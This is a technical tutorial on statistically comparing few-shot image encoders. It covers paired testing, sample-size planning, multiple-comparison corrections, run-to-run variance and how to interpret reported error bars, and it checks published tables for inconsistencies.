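The standard error of 0.34 assumes that the two encoders are scored on separate episodes. Scoring both on the same episodes usually makes it smaller. For example, the encoders might score 70% and 68% on an easy episode, and 40% and 37% on a hard one. Each encoder's accuracy changes by about 30 points between the episodes, but the difference between the encoders changes by only 1 point.

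Let $A_t$ and $B_t$ be the accuracies of the two encoders on episode t, with means a and b. The variance of the difference is the average of $\big((A_t - a) - (B_t - b)\big)^2$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_t - B_t) = \mathrm{Var}(A_t) + \mathrm{Var}(B_t) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A_t, B_t)$$

The covariance is positive when the encoders tend to have low accuracy on the same episodes. If both have the same episode standard deviation σ and their accuracies have correlation r, the variance of the difference in accuracy on an episode is 2σ²(1 − r). If the encoders are tested on separately sampled episodes, r is 0 and the variance is 2σ².

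Lafargue and colleagues measured a correlation of r = 0.675 on traffic signs, so pairing would remove about two thirds of the variance of the difference there. They describe the difference as less variable than a single accuracy, which is true only when r is above 0.5. If each encoder's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the paired difference has a standard deviation of 8.1 points at r = 0.675 and 11.8 at r = 0.3. Pairing helps in both cases, because separate episodes give 14.1.

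To see a true difference δ as significant in 80% of runs, an evaluator needs δ to be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 reach the significance threshold, and another 0.84 put 80% of runs beyond it. The number of paired episodes is therefore

$$T = 2(1-r)\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For σ = 10 and a difference of one point:

| Correlation between the encoders | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
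| 0 (separate episodes) | 1,570 for each encoder |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0.675 | 510 |
| 0.8 | 315 |
| 0.9 | 155 |

At a correlation of 0.675, running both encoders on the same 510 episodes requires fitting 1,020 heads, instead of 3,140 with separate episodes for each encoder. The correlations that Arnold and colleagues found between networks, 0.49 to 0.72, would cut the number of episodes by roughly 50% to 70%. This is only a guide because they ranked episodes by loss, not accuracy. Two versions of one encoder, such as MoCo v2 with and without AugSelf, probably correlate more strongly than two encoders with different pretraining.

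The correlation could also change the verdict on MoCo v2's five-shot gain of 0.43 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to testing language models, gives the formula for combining two published standard errors with a correlation. In half-widths it reads

$$h_{A-B} = \sqrt{h_A^2 + h_B^2 - 2\,r\,h_A h_B}$$

With r = 0, the gap is 0.43 ± 0.67, which is not significant. If the two encoders shared their episodes and r was 0.675, the gap is 0.43 ± 0.38, which is significant; the threshold is r = 0.59. Miller recommends publishing the correlation next to the scores so that readers can do this calculation. In his worked example, he says that pairing reduces the variance by a third when the correlation is 0.5, but his figures give a reduction of a half.

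### Running the comparison

1. Score both encoders on one saved list of episodes.
2. Apply the same preprocessing rule to both, and treat their features the same way (centring, scaling, penalty).
3. Subtract the accuracies episode by episode to get $D_t = A_t - B_t$.
4. Report the mean difference with its interval, where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the $D_t$:

$$\bar D \pm \frac{1.96\, s_D}{\sqrt{T}}$$

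A pilot of 100 episodes with both encoders gives $s_D$ directly, so the evaluator can plan with $T = (2.8\,s_D/\delta)^2$ without needing r. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, also computes sample sizes at 80% power and lets the user set how strongly the two models' errors are linked. But it works with items scored right or wrong, whereas an episode accuracy is an average over 75 queries, so the formula with $s_D$ fits better here.

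The correlation from the full run is also a useful check on the pairing. If it is near zero on a dataset with a large σ, the two lists of accuracies are probably in different orders, or one encoder ran on different episodes. The mean difference can't reveal this, because shuffling one list leaves both averages unchanged.

### What pairing changed for Lafargue and colleagues

Lafargue and colleagues tried pairing on six combinations of encoder and head, using CLIP and DINO, each with logistic regression, nearest centroid and fine-tuning. The six combinations form 15 pairs, which gives 135 comparisons across nine datasets. Their paired tests used episodes that shared no images, so the results are open confidence intervals for the difference.

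| Procedure | Conclusive comparisons |
|---|---|
| Closed intervals, unpaired | 114 |
| Open intervals, unpaired | 57 |
| Open intervals, paired | 94 |
| Open intervals, paired, with the best number of queries | 97 |

Pairing makes most of the comparisons that become inconclusive with open intervals conclusive again, and tuning Q adds only three more. Lafargue and colleagues tuned Q for the interval of a single score and assumed that the same value would be best for the difference between two scores.

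Of the 114 comparisons that were conclusive under the usual method, 27 became inconclusive with open intervals and conclusive again with pairing. In 12, the paired test did not confirm the difference, and in one it reversed the winner.

These counts don't fit together. If only 94 comparisons were conclusive with pairing, at least 20 of the 114 must have gone unconfirmed, not 12. According to a figure caption, Omniglot was left out of the tally "for technical reasons", which would leave 120 comparisons and might explain part of the mismatch. The ranking of the procedures is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, and it is what theory predicts.

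### The reversal on traffic signs

In the reversed comparison, fine-tuned DINO beat CLIP with a nearest-centroid head under the usual method, but the paired test found CLIP significantly better. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can win on one dataset and lose on the population that dataset came from.

Pairing can't have caused the reversal. The mean of the differences is always the difference of the means, so on any one set of episodes a paired test and a comparison of averages must favour the same encoder. What changed was the sampler. The usual method drew 600 episodes with reuse, while the paired test used episodes without reuse, and those lowered every score on traffic signs by a different amount:

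| Method | With reuse | Without reuse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, logistic regression | 82.99 | 77.02 | −5.97 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 83.64 | 76.69 | −6.95 |
| DINO, logistic regression | 83.63 | 75.58 | −8.05 |
| DINO, fine-tuned | 84.20 | 74.93 | −9.27 |

Fine-tuned DINO drops from first to last, swapping places with CLIP with logistic regression. Both samplers drew from the same 39,252 images, so the reversal is not evidence about a wider population. The small classes probably ran out of images early, leaving only the most photographed signs, and DINO seems to do worse than CLIP on those.

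The reversal happens because the usual sampler weights all signs equally, while the other gives common signs more weight. Someone building a sign reader for cars could reasonably prefer the second weighting, since drivers see common signs most often, but should choose it before seeing which encoder scores higher under it.

### More than two encoders

Comparing many encoders makes a false finding more likely, as does repeatedly checking one comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions, and repeated the simulation 2,000 times. In 19% of the runs, at least one of the six pairs of models looked significantly different, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. The rate is lower because comparisons that share a model tend to produce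 false positives together.

The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It brought the rate in the simulation down to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the encoders are equally good.)
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
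3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. That comparison and all later ones are inconclusive.

Luo and colleagues published ten p-values that can serve as an example. On each FewTrans dataset, they ran a paired test of full fine-tuning against LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The five smallest p-values, all on datasets where LoRA was ahead, are:

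| Dataset | LoRA's lead | p-value | Holm's threshold | Conclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.24 | 0.0003 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | Yes |
| ImageNet | 1.68 | 0.0004 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | Yes |
| Flowers | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | Yes |
| EuroSAT | 1.81 | 0.0092 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | No, stop here |
| Textures | 1.07 | 0.0562 | not reached | No |

Without the correction, the difference on EuroSAT would be the fourth significant one. The lead there is almost twice as large as on Flowers, but accuracy varies much more between EuroSAT tasks.

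Bonferroni would have kept the same three datasets, but the two methods disagree on the 24 AugSelf comparisons. MoCo v2's one-shot gain of 0.71 points has a p-value of 0.018, far above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/24, or about 0.002. Holm's method first accepts the 22 gains with tiny p-values and then compares 0.018 with 0.05/2, so this gain passes and only the 0.43-point gain fails.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. "AugSelf helps on at least one dataset" needs a correction, because one lucky result out of 24 would be enough to support it. "AugSelf helps in all cases" requires every test to pass at 5%, but no correction, because every comparison without a real gain would have to pass by chance for the claim to be wrongly accepted.

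Rankings of similar models look fragile once the tests are corrected for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes scored six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either correction method. One of those three fell just short in a different but equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. Pairing the scores by question didn't change the initial count of five and narrowed the standard errors by only about a fifth, so its benefit can be small when the models agree only weakly on which items are hard.

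An evaluator who wants to claim that one method is better in general can also test the average over many datasets. *RepICL* does this to compare heads, scoring every method on identical episodes and running paired tests with the dataset as the unit of analysis. Its new head, a network that learns to classify from examples, beat logistic regression by 0.30 to 1.26 points in all 12 settings, and the difference was significant in 10.

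In two of those settings the gain was 0.48 points. It was significant at the 0.1% level across 19 text datasets but not significant across 11 image and audio datasets. When the dataset is the unit of analysis, a gain has to repeat across datasets to be significant, so running more episodes can't make up for having only 11 datasets.

### What pairing can't fix

Pairing, which means testing both encoders on the same episodes, removes the variation in difficulty that they share, but not the effect of reusing images across episodes. On one-shot CUB200, the supervised encoder of Lee and colleagues leads SimSiam by 1.01 points. If the two encoders' paired accuracies had a correlation of 0.675, the closed interval over 2,000 episodes would be about ±0.4, narrow enough to establish the lead on these photographs. Using each image only once, with 15 queries per class, leaves about 120 episodes and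 widens the interval to about ±1.6, so the lead might not hold on new photographs of the same species.

The remedies for a single score also work for a difference, with $D_t$ replacing $A_t$ in the formulas. Combining repeated passes without reuse gives an interval for the lead on new images, and leaving out one class at a time gives one for the lead on new classes.

Even a strict correction for multiple comparisons doesn't account for episodes reusing test images. *Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices* (2026) applies Bonferroni to 135 comparisons of plant-disease classifiers, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.00037. But it treats 1,000 episodes sampled from the same test images as independent, so its p-values are still too small for any claim about new leaves.

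Images that resemble each other cause the same problem. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) compares 64 encoders on separating trees from their background and judging depth. Its 240 test frames show only five scenes, each from 48 viewpoints, so the paper resamples whole scenes 2,000 times and reranks the encoders each time. Because every encoder was tested on the same frames, the difficulty of a scene cancelled out, and the ranking was much more stable than the separate error bars suggested. Five scenes are still very few, since they allow only 126 distinct resamples.

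The same study trained each model only once, which its researchers call its most serious limitation. A paired test compares two particular sets of weights, so it doesn't show whether AugSelf would still win if someone pretrained both encoders again with different random seeds.

Accuracies near 100% cause a different failure, in which the interval has no width. Lafargue and colleagues compared fine-tuning with logistic regression for DINOv2 on 10-shot bird episodes and got a difference of 0.000 ± 0.000, because the two methods scored the same in every episode, most likely 100%. As with a single score, this can happen by chance when there are few episodes, and the other differences published for that setting imply that there were only about 17 episodes.

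A sign test is a useful check in such cases. It ignores ties and counts how many of the remaining episodes each encoder wins. If one encoder wins every untied episode, it needs at least six wins for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Six wins give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If fewer than six episodes separate the encoders, the evaluator needs harder episodes.

### A significant difference may not matter

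With enough episodes, a lead can be significant even when it is too small to matter. On a hard dataset with $s_D$ = 8.1, a paired run of 100,000 episodes has an interval of ±0.05 points, so a lead of 0.1 points is significant, but few people would change encoders for it.

Over all ten datasets, Luo and colleagues found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 0.85 points, with a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value doesn't quite fit the 6,000 tasks they state, but the argument doesn't depend on it. They call the difference negligible because it is only 0.22 times the standard deviation of the per-task differences, a ratio known as Cohen's d. If the per-task differences follow a bell curve, LoRA would win about 59% of tasks.

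Cohen's d is a sensible measure for someone who faces a single task, where luck with the images matters more than a 0.85-point gain. It is less useful for ranking encoders, because it depends on how much the episodes vary. Using more queries per episode would make the differences less noisy and raise d without improving either method.

It is more informative to compare the interval for the difference, in points, with the smallest gain that would change a decision. The figures of Luo and colleagues imply an interval of about 0.5 to 1.2 points in LoRA's favour. This supports switching for someone who needs a gain of half a point, but not for someone who needs two points. If the threshold is one point, the interval includes it and the evaluator needs more episodes. The interval is also useful when a difference isn't significant. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 means that the encoders are nearly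 equal on that dataset, while one from −3 to 4 means that either could be several points better.

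## Reporting results and checking published tables

A paired test compares two particular sets of weights, however many episodes it uses. Whether the method that produced the better weights would score higher again after retraining depends on how much accuracy varies among encoders trained with the same method.

### Several encoders from one method

Sbai and colleagues found that their Wide ResNet's accuracy varied far more between runs when they drew its 64 training classes at random, and they found the same with three other networks. The scores are 5-way 1-shot accuracies on miniImageNet, in percent, over three runs.

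| Network | Standard classes | Random classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 61.62 ± 0.17 | 58.49 ± 2.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 60.85 ± 0.17 | 57.51 ± 1.79 |
| ResNet-10 | 59.06 ± 0.35 | 56.06 ± 1.74 |
| Four layers | 48.62 ± 0.09 | 46.87 ± 0.70 |

The ± values are 5 to 13 times larger with random classes, and episode noise is too small to explain the difference. The supplement doesn't state whether the runs with standard classes retrained the network or only drew new episodes, so the small ± values in that column may not include variation between training runs.

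Three runs are enough to show that the spread is large, but too few to estimate the average precisely. With a standard deviation of 2.29, the average of three runs has a 95% interval of about ±5.7, because Student's t multiplier for three values is 4.30. That interval includes the 61.62 from the standard classes.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of this kind of variation on five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and text classification. They changed one source at a time and retrained the model 200 times for each. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the random starting weights generally caused less than half as much. The choice of training settings caused about as much variance as the starting weights.

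Researchers who repeat their training often change only the random starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this adds little precision. Even on the task where it worked best, averaging up to 100 such runs was only as precise as averaging two runs that varied everything, including the hyperparameter search. Runs that differ only in their starting weights share the same data and hyperparameters, so averaging them doesn't remove the error from those choices.

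For few-shot scores, let $V_E$ be the variance in accuracy between encoders trained by the same method, and R the number of encoders. If each encoder has its own T episodes, the variance of the overall average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = \frac{V_E}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2}{R\,T}$$

Suppose the accuracies of encoders from one method have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the per-episode σ is 10.7, as on one-shot CUB200. Scoring a single encoder on 2,000 episodes then estimates the method's average accuracy to within about ±2.0 points, and using 100,000 episodes doesn't noticeably narrow that interval. Scoring five encoders on 400 episodes each also requires fitting 2,000 heads, but gives about ±1.0. If the evaluator has to estimate the spread between encoders from those five scores, as is usual in practice, the interval widens to about ±1.4.

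The number of pretrained encoders a comparison needs depends on its claim. Someone choosing between the published weights of CLIP and DINOv2 will use those exact weights, so one encoder of each is enough. A paper that proposes a new pretraining method needs several encoders, ideally trained on different data as well as from different starting weights. If that is too expensive, the paper should limit its claim to the encoder it trained.

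Results from several encoders should give the variation between encoders and the uncertainty from sampling episodes as separate numbers, for example "62.5% on average over five encoders, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between encoders; each encoder's score has a 95% interval of ±0.5 over 2,000 episodes". Applying the usual formula to all 10,000 episodes pooled together would give ±0.2 and hide the variation between encoders.

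Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing two methods by counting how often one beats the other across paired training runs. They accept an improvement if the confidence interval for that share has a lower bound above 50% and an upper bound above 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per method, this test missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. Few teams can pretrain an image encoder 50 times, so for most the result is useful mainly as a warning against comparing single runs.

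### What the "±" means

A "±" in a table can be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. For SimSiam on one-shot CUB200, these would be 10.7, 0.24 and 0.47. Captions should specify which one the table reports, but many don't.

A reader can often work it out by calculating the σ that each reading implies. There is a lower limit on σ, because luck with the queries alone makes accuracy vary between episodes. When the sampler draws classes at random,

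$$\sigma \ge \sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_1)}{NQ}}$$

where $m_1$ is the mean accuracy. If some classes are easier than others, the query noise falls below this value, but the differences between sets of classes add more variance than that removes. For SimSiam, the limit is 5.7 points. If its ±0.47 were a standard deviation, it would be far below the limit, and if it were a standard error, σ would be an implausible 21 points. Only the 95% interval fits.

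*Meta-Learning Guided Pruning for Few-Shot Plant Pathology on Edge Devices* shows how confusing a mixture can be. The paper gives some scores with a standard deviation between episodes (2.3 points), some with a standard deviation between five cross-validation folds (0.04 points), and some with 95% intervals. The captions do label them, which makes it possible to recompute the intervals from the 1,000 test episodes:

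| Setting | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Published interval | Recomputed interval | Episodes that would give the published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | 89.4 | 2.8 | ±2.3 | ±0.17 | 6 |
| 5-way 5-shot | 96.6 | 2.3 | ±1.1 | ±0.14 | 17 |
| 5-way 10-shot | 98.3 | 1.4 | ±0.6 | ±0.09 | 21 |

The three published intervals are 7 to 13 times too wide for 1,000 episodes, and no single number of episodes would produce all of them. The paper also recommends ±2.3 as the realistic uncertainty when comparing methods, but that figure describes a single episode, and an average over 1,000 episodes is far more precise.

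The standard deviations are implausible too. Another table lists an accuracy of 83.2% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, for the same number of classes and shots but a harder split of the images. With 15 queries per class, as in the paper's training episodes, the lower limit on the standard deviation is 4.3 points. A standard deviation of 1.8 points would require at least 86 queries per class.

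The corrected p-values contain another error. The paper states that every comparison remains significant after Bonferroni correction for 135 tests, but one has a p-value of 0.0008, above the threshold of 0.00037. Its adjusted value of 0.024 is 30 times the original, when it should be 135 times.

Ye, Zhou and Zou (2026) define their ± properly in *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition*, where each caption states that it is the sample standard deviation. They drew 10 support sets for each dataset and number of shots, and used the same 10 for every few-shot method. They gave no ± for CLIP without labelled images, whose score doesn't depend on a support set.

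With that information, a reader can test the paper's claims. At 16 shots on the leaf photographs, the paper's method scored 93.16 ± 0.57 and the runner-up 91.41 ± 0.59. Each score's standard error is its standard deviation divided by √10, so the gap of 1.75 points is 6.7 standard errors of the difference. On the Cassava field photographs, the scores were 79.30 ± 2.68 and 77.87 ± 2.38, a gap of 1.3 standard errors. A paired analysis might still find a real difference, but it needs each method's 10 separate scores.

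### The best episode

Khale and Srivastava (2025), in *Balanced Few-Shot Episodic Learning for Accurate Retinal Disease Diagnosis*, tested a network on photographs of the retina. They report up to 90.0% accuracy in the best episodes and 44.0% on average over 100 episodes. The episodes were 5-way 5-shot with two queries per class, so each had ten queries, its accuracy could change only in steps of 10 points, and 90% means nine correct answers.

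Suppose every episode were equally hard and the network had a 44% chance of getting each query right. The chance of at least nine correct answers in one episode is then

$$10 \times 0.44^9 \times 0.56 + 0.44^{10} \approx 0.0037$$

A network that averages 44% has a 31% chance of reaching 90% in at least one of 100 episodes. If its true accuracy also varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical, the chance rises to about 70%. One would therefore expect a best episode of 90% from such a network.

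The best episode's accuracy also tends to rise with the number of episodes, even though the network stays the same. With 1,000 episodes, the best one has a 98% chance of reaching 90%, even when all of them are equally hard. The paper's abstract mentions 1,000 test episodes, but its results section has 100, which at ten queries each makes 1,000 test images. Query noise alone makes the average of 44.0% uncertain by at least 3 points.

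In a comparison of encoders, ResNet-34 has an accuracy of 44.00% and an F1 score of 38.46%, the same as the averages reported earlier. ResNet-50 has 90.00% and 89.33%, the same as the best episodes. Khale and Srivastava chose ResNet-50 for their final network, so if that network averages 44%, the comparison can't be right. It probably compares one network's best episodes with an average, and it doesn't support choosing the larger encoder.

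### Checking a p-value against its effect size

A paired test produces several numbers that have to agree with each other. The test statistic t is the mean difference divided by its standard error, while Cohen's d divides it by the standard deviation of the differences. With n episodes, the standard error is smaller than that standard deviation by a factor of √n, so

$$t = d\sqrt{n}$$

Anyone who knows d and n can calculate t and look up the p-value. Luo and colleagues report testing full fine-tuning against LoRA on 600 tasks per dataset, or 6,000 in total, and the calculation gives a surprising result.

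| Dataset | Published d | Published p | p with 600 tasks per dataset | p with 50 tasks per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | −0.10 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| Plant Disease | 0.23 | 0.11 | below 0.000001 | 0.11 |
| EuroSAT | −0.38 | 0.0092 | below 0.000001 | 0.0098 |
| All ten | −0.22 | 0.0000009 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.000001 |

For all ten datasets, the p-values and d values are consistent with about 50 tasks, up to rounding, and not with 600. The p-values could still come from 600 tasks if every d were wrong. But the differences between the two methods on Aircraft would then have a standard deviation of about 15 points instead of 4, which is unlikely for two ways of adapting the same network to the same images.

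This recalculation uses rounded figures. Another experiment in the paper, which did use 50 tasks, has the same Aircraft accuracy (63.39%) but a different EuroSAT accuracy, so the match is weak evidence. The code or the accuracies for each task would settle the question.

The number of tasks affects the conclusion. Luo and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods on six of the ten datasets. With 600 tasks and the same values of d, only Fungi would show no significant difference. With 50 tasks, the Aircraft test could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.7 points or more, so its result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

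### Combining datasets

Results for each dataset should come first, because an average can hide large disagreements. These are FewTrans scores, in percent, for three encoders that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned:

| Dataset | CLIP-base | DINOv2-small | DINOv2-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.8 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Plant Disease | 77.2 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| Fungi | 54.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Average of all ten | 82.7 | 82.8 | 85.3 |

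CLIP-base and DINOv2-small are tied on average, but one leads by more than 11 points on Aircraft and the other by more than 11 points on Plant Disease. They shouldn't be treated as equivalent for classifying leaves.

DINOv2-base has the highest average, but CLIP-base beats it on six of the ten datasets. DINOv2-base leads because of Fungi and Plant Disease, and CLIP-base would be a point ahead without them. Part of the gap may not be due to the image encoder, because these CLIP scores also rely on a text encoder applied to the class names, and many of the fungi have rare Latin names. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's image encoder, its accuracy on Plant Disease was 83.7%.

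A paper that tests on three datasets could therefore accurately report either CLIP-base or DINOv2-base as better, depending on which three it uses. CLIP-base has the higher average in 33 of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten datasets.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, found the same problem in several established benchmarks. SuperGLUE has eight language tasks, and ranking about 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners. They also scored 32 models on VTAB, which has 19 image tasks in natural, specialised and structured categories. Each category had a different winner, and the rankings on some individual tasks were negatively correlated with the overall ranking.

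A plain average gives more influence to datasets on which encoders differ a lot, such as Fungi. It also counts images twice when two datasets share them. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two of VTAB's tasks use the same images, and adding CIFAR-FS to a comparison that already includes FC100 would also repeat images. One remedy is to average within each group of related datasets and then across groups.

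Another remedy is to rank the encoders on each dataset and average the ranks, so that a 20-point lead on Fungi counts no more than a 1-point lead on textures. Among all ten encoders in FewTrans, DINOv2-base has an average rank of 1.9 and CLIP-base 3.2, mainly because CLIP-base comes ninth on Fungi and Plant Disease. With only these two encoders in the table, CLIP-base would have the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. An average rank therefore depends on which other encoders are in the table. Ranking also treats tiny leads as real. To reduce this problem, Dehghani and colleagues suggest giving the same rank to scores in the same 1% band.

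To test two encoders across datasets, an evaluator can use Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which uses the order of the differences but not their exact size:

1. Subtract one encoder's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets that each encoder won.
4. Compare the smaller sum with the critical value, which is 8 for ten datasets at the 5% level.

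For CLIP-base and DINOv2-base, the sums are 23 and 32, so the ten datasets don't show that either is better in general. With only three datasets, such as FC100, CUB200 and Plant Disease, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, when one encoder wins all three. The test needs at least six datasets to give a p-value below 0.05.

The ± beside an average over datasets also needs checking. For all ten encoders in FewTrans, the published ± matches the root mean square of the ten per-dataset ± values, which is the typical uncertainty for one dataset. An average over ten datasets is more precise, by a factor of √10 if the errors are independent, so the ±0.9 for DINOv2-base should be about ±0.3.

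This affects one of the paper's conclusions. Luo and colleagues note that MAE and iBOT, the worst and best of five encoders trained on ImageNet, differ by only 0.6 points, less than the confidence interval. With the corrected values, the interval for that difference is about ±0.5, smaller than the gap. The result is still borderline, because comparing the best and worst of five encoders makes a large gap more likely by chance. A paired test on the same tasks would be more sensitive.

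### What to report

A results section should let a reader repeat the evaluation and redo the calculations above. It should include:

- the encoder, its pretraining data, and how many separately trained copies the scores cover;
- the version of each dataset, its number of classes and images, any held-out part, and any overlap with the pretraining data;
- N, K, Q and T, whether episodes reuse images, and a file listing the saved episodes;
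- the image preprocessing, any centring or scaling of the features, the type of head, and its penalty and how the evaluator chose it;
- what the "±" is, the formula behind it, and the episode standard deviation σ;
- for each comparison, the mean paired difference with its interval, and the total number of comparisons;
- results for every dataset before any average, with the rule for averaging;
- every encoder, setting and dataset the evaluator tried, including those left out of the final table.

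Publishing the accuracy of every episode also helps. The file is small for 2,000 episodes, and it would have resolved most of the doubts about the tables above.

Most of the list fits into a sentence. Here is one for SimSiam's five-shot score on CUB200, assuming 15 queries per class, scikit-learn's default penalty, unscaled features and a single pretraining run:

> A frozen ResNet-50 from one SimSiam pretraining run on ImageNet100 averaged 62.48% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot CUB200 over 2,000 episodes (σ = 11.0 points). The episodes drew on all 200 species and 11,780 of the 11,788 photographs, with 15 queries per class. The head was a logistic regression with γ = 1, fitted to unscaled features. The 95% interval is ±0.48 points for new episodes from these photographs and at most about ±2.4 points for new photographs of the same species. Neither interval covers other species or a repeat of the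 pretraining.
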